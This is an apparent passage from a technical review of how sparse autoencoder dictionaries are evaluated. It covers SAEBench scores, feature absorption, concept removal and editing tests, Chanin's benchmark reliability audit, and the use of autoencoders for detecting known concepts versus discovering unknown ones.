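SAEBench tests each description on some texts that activate the latent and some random ones. This procedure is poor at detecting missing cases. If a dog latent fires on every breed except labradors, its description will probably be "dogs", which will give wrong predictions only for labradors. Labradors don't activate the latent, so they can appear only among the random texts. If one text in a thousand mentions a labrador, ten random texts will include one only about 1% of the time. A latent for "red square" can also get a perfect score, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

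The SAEBench results fit this concern. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, descriptions of the latents generally became more accurate, but absorption got worse in every design, if only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. Larger dictionaries have more narrow latents, which are easier to describe.

A good latent can also score low because its description is bad. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

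*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) compares the SAEBench scores of Gemma autoencoders with a theory of the tradeoff between reconstruction, the information in the code and the mixing of concepts. None of the widely used scores clearly followed the predicted pattern, and the automatic interpretation score was furthest from it. The theory could be wrong, but the result is another reason not to treat a high automatic interpretation score as evidence that a latent represents only one feature.

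### Removing and editing concepts

Changing a latent tests whether it affects the network's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends three checks. Removing a latent should remove its concept from the model's responses (necessity), activating it alone should produce the concept (sufficiency), and its effects should match that concept and no other (specificity).

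The absorbing code fails two of these. Zeroing the dog latent leaves the dog direction in place for every labrador, so that latent is not necessary for "dog". Zeroing the labrador latent removes the dog direction as well as the labrador direction, so that latent is not specific to "labrador".

A correct dictionary can also score badly when feature directions overlap. Suppose "dog" is $(1, 0)$ and "labrador" is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A labrador's activation is $(1.6, 0.8)$, and zeroing a correct labrador latent leaves $(1, 0)$. The output of a probe along the dog direction then drops from 1.6 to 1, although the dog latent hasn't changed. TPP could count this drop as a sign that the dictionary mixes the two concepts.

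RAVEL has a similar difficulty with correlated facts. A dictionary scores well if it can be used to change the network's country for Paris to Japan without changing the city's language. Countries and languages are strongly related in text, and a network might store them partly together. A dictionary that correctly described such a network would then get a low score.

An edit can also succeed when the dictionary does not separate the features. If a dictionary has one latent for each combination of colour and shape, turning a red square into a blue square takes one removal and one addition, just as it would with separate latents for colour and shape. Makelov and colleagues noticed that an autoencoder could pass their editing test this way, so they also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit replaces. In this example, the edit replaces all of the reconstruction with combined latents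 and half of it with separate latents.

On this test, TopK autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences were competitive with the supervised dictionary. Standard L1 autoencoders did much worse, and worse still when trained on general web text. An autoencoder can therefore find separate latents for these attributes without labels, at least in narrow data where the attributes vary independently.

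Removing a concept may also work simply because the edit damages the activation. For edits meant to stop a model from revealing personal data, *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) compares the chosen edits with matched random ones to see whether a measure such as the rate of leaked email addresses differs between the two. Without this control, a drop in leaks doesn't show that the researcher has found the right latents.

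### Are the tests reliable?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the main quality scores in SAEBench. It leaves out absorption, which is meant to diagnose one fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models. It includes a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of 5.

He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The last column shows how much two autoencoders' scores must differ, with one run each, for the difference to be statistically reliable.

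| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. The SCR figure also affects the earlier comparison of architectures in *OrtSAE*, where SCR appeared as "bias removal". If that comparison was about as noisy as Chanin's, OrtSAE's lead of 0.014 over BatchTopK means little.

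Chanin then tracked the scores during training. When he removed 500 latents, SCR and TPP both fell as training continued. When he removed the usual 10, SCR still fell in two of four autoencoders. Selecting autoencoders by these scores would therefore favour one that had barely started training.

Small design changes were hard to detect with any of the tests. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL's combined score and two versions of sparse probing on 113 datasets. For several of the remaining scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trains each variant once could therefore easily prefer a design because of its seed.

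A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used the artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, where the features are known. He trained 35 autoencoders and ranked them on versions of three SAEBench tests and on MCC, which measures how well decoder directions match the true ones. He then compared the test rankings with the MCC ranking using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely.

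| Test on artificial data | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature (1 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations that include features too rare for the dictionary (1 or 16 latents) | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10 or 500 latents removed) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 latents removed) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best overall, but it could not distinguish good dictionaries from better ones. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with more than 99% accuracy for almost every autoencoder, even though the autoencoders' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can combine several imperfect latents, as it can with the dog and labrador latents.

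Despite SCR's correlation of 0.65, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher on it than a perfect dictionary, which Chanin made from the true directions with exactly the right codes. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for the misleading cue, so removing ten latents also removes nine that represent something else.

MCC can still penalise equally accurate descriptions of nested features, but this objection to MCC doesn't justify SCR. SCR is meant to reward dictionaries that isolate a concept in a few latents, and the perfect dictionary isolates each feature in one latent.

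Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka autoencoders best on five of their eight tests: SCR, TPP, absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Losing the first two weakens part of the case for these autoencoders. The audit couldn't check automatic interpretation or RAVEL against known features, because artificial activations have no text to describe and no language model to edit. RAVEL's low noise therefore shows only that its combined score is repeatable.

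### Different uses favour different codes

Karvonen and colleagues found that no single L0 was best on every test, and argued against combining the scores because any weighting would be arbitrary. Perhaps the intended use should decide what the autoencoder outputs. The table applies this idea to the dog and labrador codes, with perpendicular features of strength 1. A real labrador's activation is $d + l$. To add a labrador, the researcher adds the labrador latent's usual contribution and changes nothing else.

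| Goal | Both latents fire | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Detect dogs with the dog latent | Finds every dog | Misses labradors |
| Add a labrador where there is no dog | $l$ | $d + l$ |
| Turn another dog into a labrador | $d + l$ | $2d + l$ |
| Remove the labrador but keep the dog | $d$ | 0 |

Monitoring requires the code in which both the dog and labrador latents fire. Someone who wants a model to start talking about labradors might prefer absorption, because its labrador latent alone adds everything that a labrador normally adds, while the other code would need two latents. But with separate latents, one change gives exactly the right activation for turning a poodle into a labrador, or a labrador into an unspecified dog.

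In circuit analysis, which traces how later parts of a network use earlier ones, which code gives the shorter explanation depends on what those later parts read. If a later part reads $d$ on every dog, a general dog latent explains its input with one connection, while under absorption each breed's latent needs its own. If the later part instead responds only when its combined reading of $d$ and $l$ exceeds 1.5, absorption gives the shorter explanation. The labrador latent alone then supplies the full reading of 2, whereas the other code needs both the dog and labrador latents.

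A latent can help researchers discover a feature without firing on every example of it. Suppose a researcher wants to know why some headlines get more clicks, and the reason is that they mention dogs. If the dog and labrador latents both fire on labrador headlines, the dog latent predicts clicks perfectly. Under absorption, each latent has a correlation of 0.58 with clicks, which is enough to suggest that dogs matter. The researcher can then label the headlines for dogs directly and find the perfect relationship.

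Discovery has limits too. If the same dogs belonged to a hundred equally common breeds, with one latent per breed and no general dog latent, each latent would have a correlation of only 0.07. The researcher could easily miss the pattern, and checking hypotheses afterward would only remove false ones, not add the one that was missed.

### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help detect concepts. They trained probes for 113 labelled concepts on Gemma-2-9B, using either the original activations or up to 128 autoencoder latents. For each concept, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. Adding the autoencoder probes changed the choice for 14 concepts but slightly lowered the average test AUC.

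The researchers varied the number of examples, made one class rare and gave some examples the wrong label. The latents had no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions, although interpretable latents might be expected to help more when labels are scarce or unreliable.

Earlier work at Anthropic reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used every word of a text instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 60 datasets, they won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that used only the last word. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way to use every word.

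Absorption alone can't explain these results, because a probe with 128 latents can combine a general latent with many specific ones. A simpler explanation is that the latents are computed from the activation, so they can't contain more information than the activation does. A probe on the activation can already detect any feature that has its own direction.

Single latents also failed when the inputs changed. One detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it never fired on the French phrase. The latent might correctly represent the English phrase, but anyone who used it to monitor the concept would miss the French cases.

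### Finding unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept the negative results but argue that they concern concepts the researcher has already chosen. These results include a comparison by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, in which simple baselines beat autoencoders at detection, and prompting and fine-tuning beat them at steering. Someone who already knows the concept can label examples of it or ask the model to write about it, but neither method helps someone who doesn't know which concept to look for.

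Their main example of discovery comes from earlier work led by Movva. The method trains an autoencoder on text embeddings, selects latents that predict an outcome such as clicks on a headline, and has a language model describe them. It produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

In another example, a language model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Researchers confirmed this by changing the model's internal activity. If the latent had been less specific and fired on all animals, its activity would not have shown which word the model was planning.

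Later studies have used the same approach to compare models and examine training data, and have found patterns that a researcher might not have thought to test for. One found that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another found that human ratings used to train language models sometimes favoured toxic responses.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts usefully summarizes the evidence, but it is not a strict rule. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite newer steering and unlearning results in which autoencoders compare better with baselines, including work by Arad and colleagues on choosing which latents to steer with. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem. In their survey, Barez and colleagues similarly recommend autoencoders mainly for exploration, and supervised methods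 for concepts the researcher has already identified.

### Usefulness and what the network represents

A dictionary can be useful without describing what the network represents. In the headline study, researchers no longer need the latents once they have labelled the headlines for a concept. The concept may well predict clicks even if the embedding model has no separate feature for it, because the result is about headlines and readers.

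Poor results on a task are also weak evidence against a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a network's true features might improve probing only slightly, since a probe can already find directions in the original activations. They suggest testing this on models whose features are known, such as ones trained on board games. Prompting can likewise beat steering with a correct latent, because language models are trained to follow instructions.

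Causal experiments provide more information about the network, but they don't determine which code is better by themselves. A researcher can produce the activation $d + l$ by turning on two separate latents or one absorbing latent, and the network responds identically. The experiment shows how later layers respond to that activation. One code may describe those responses more simply, as in the circuit examples, but the other could give the simpler description for a different part of the same network. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximate description of the activations rather than as the network's true features.
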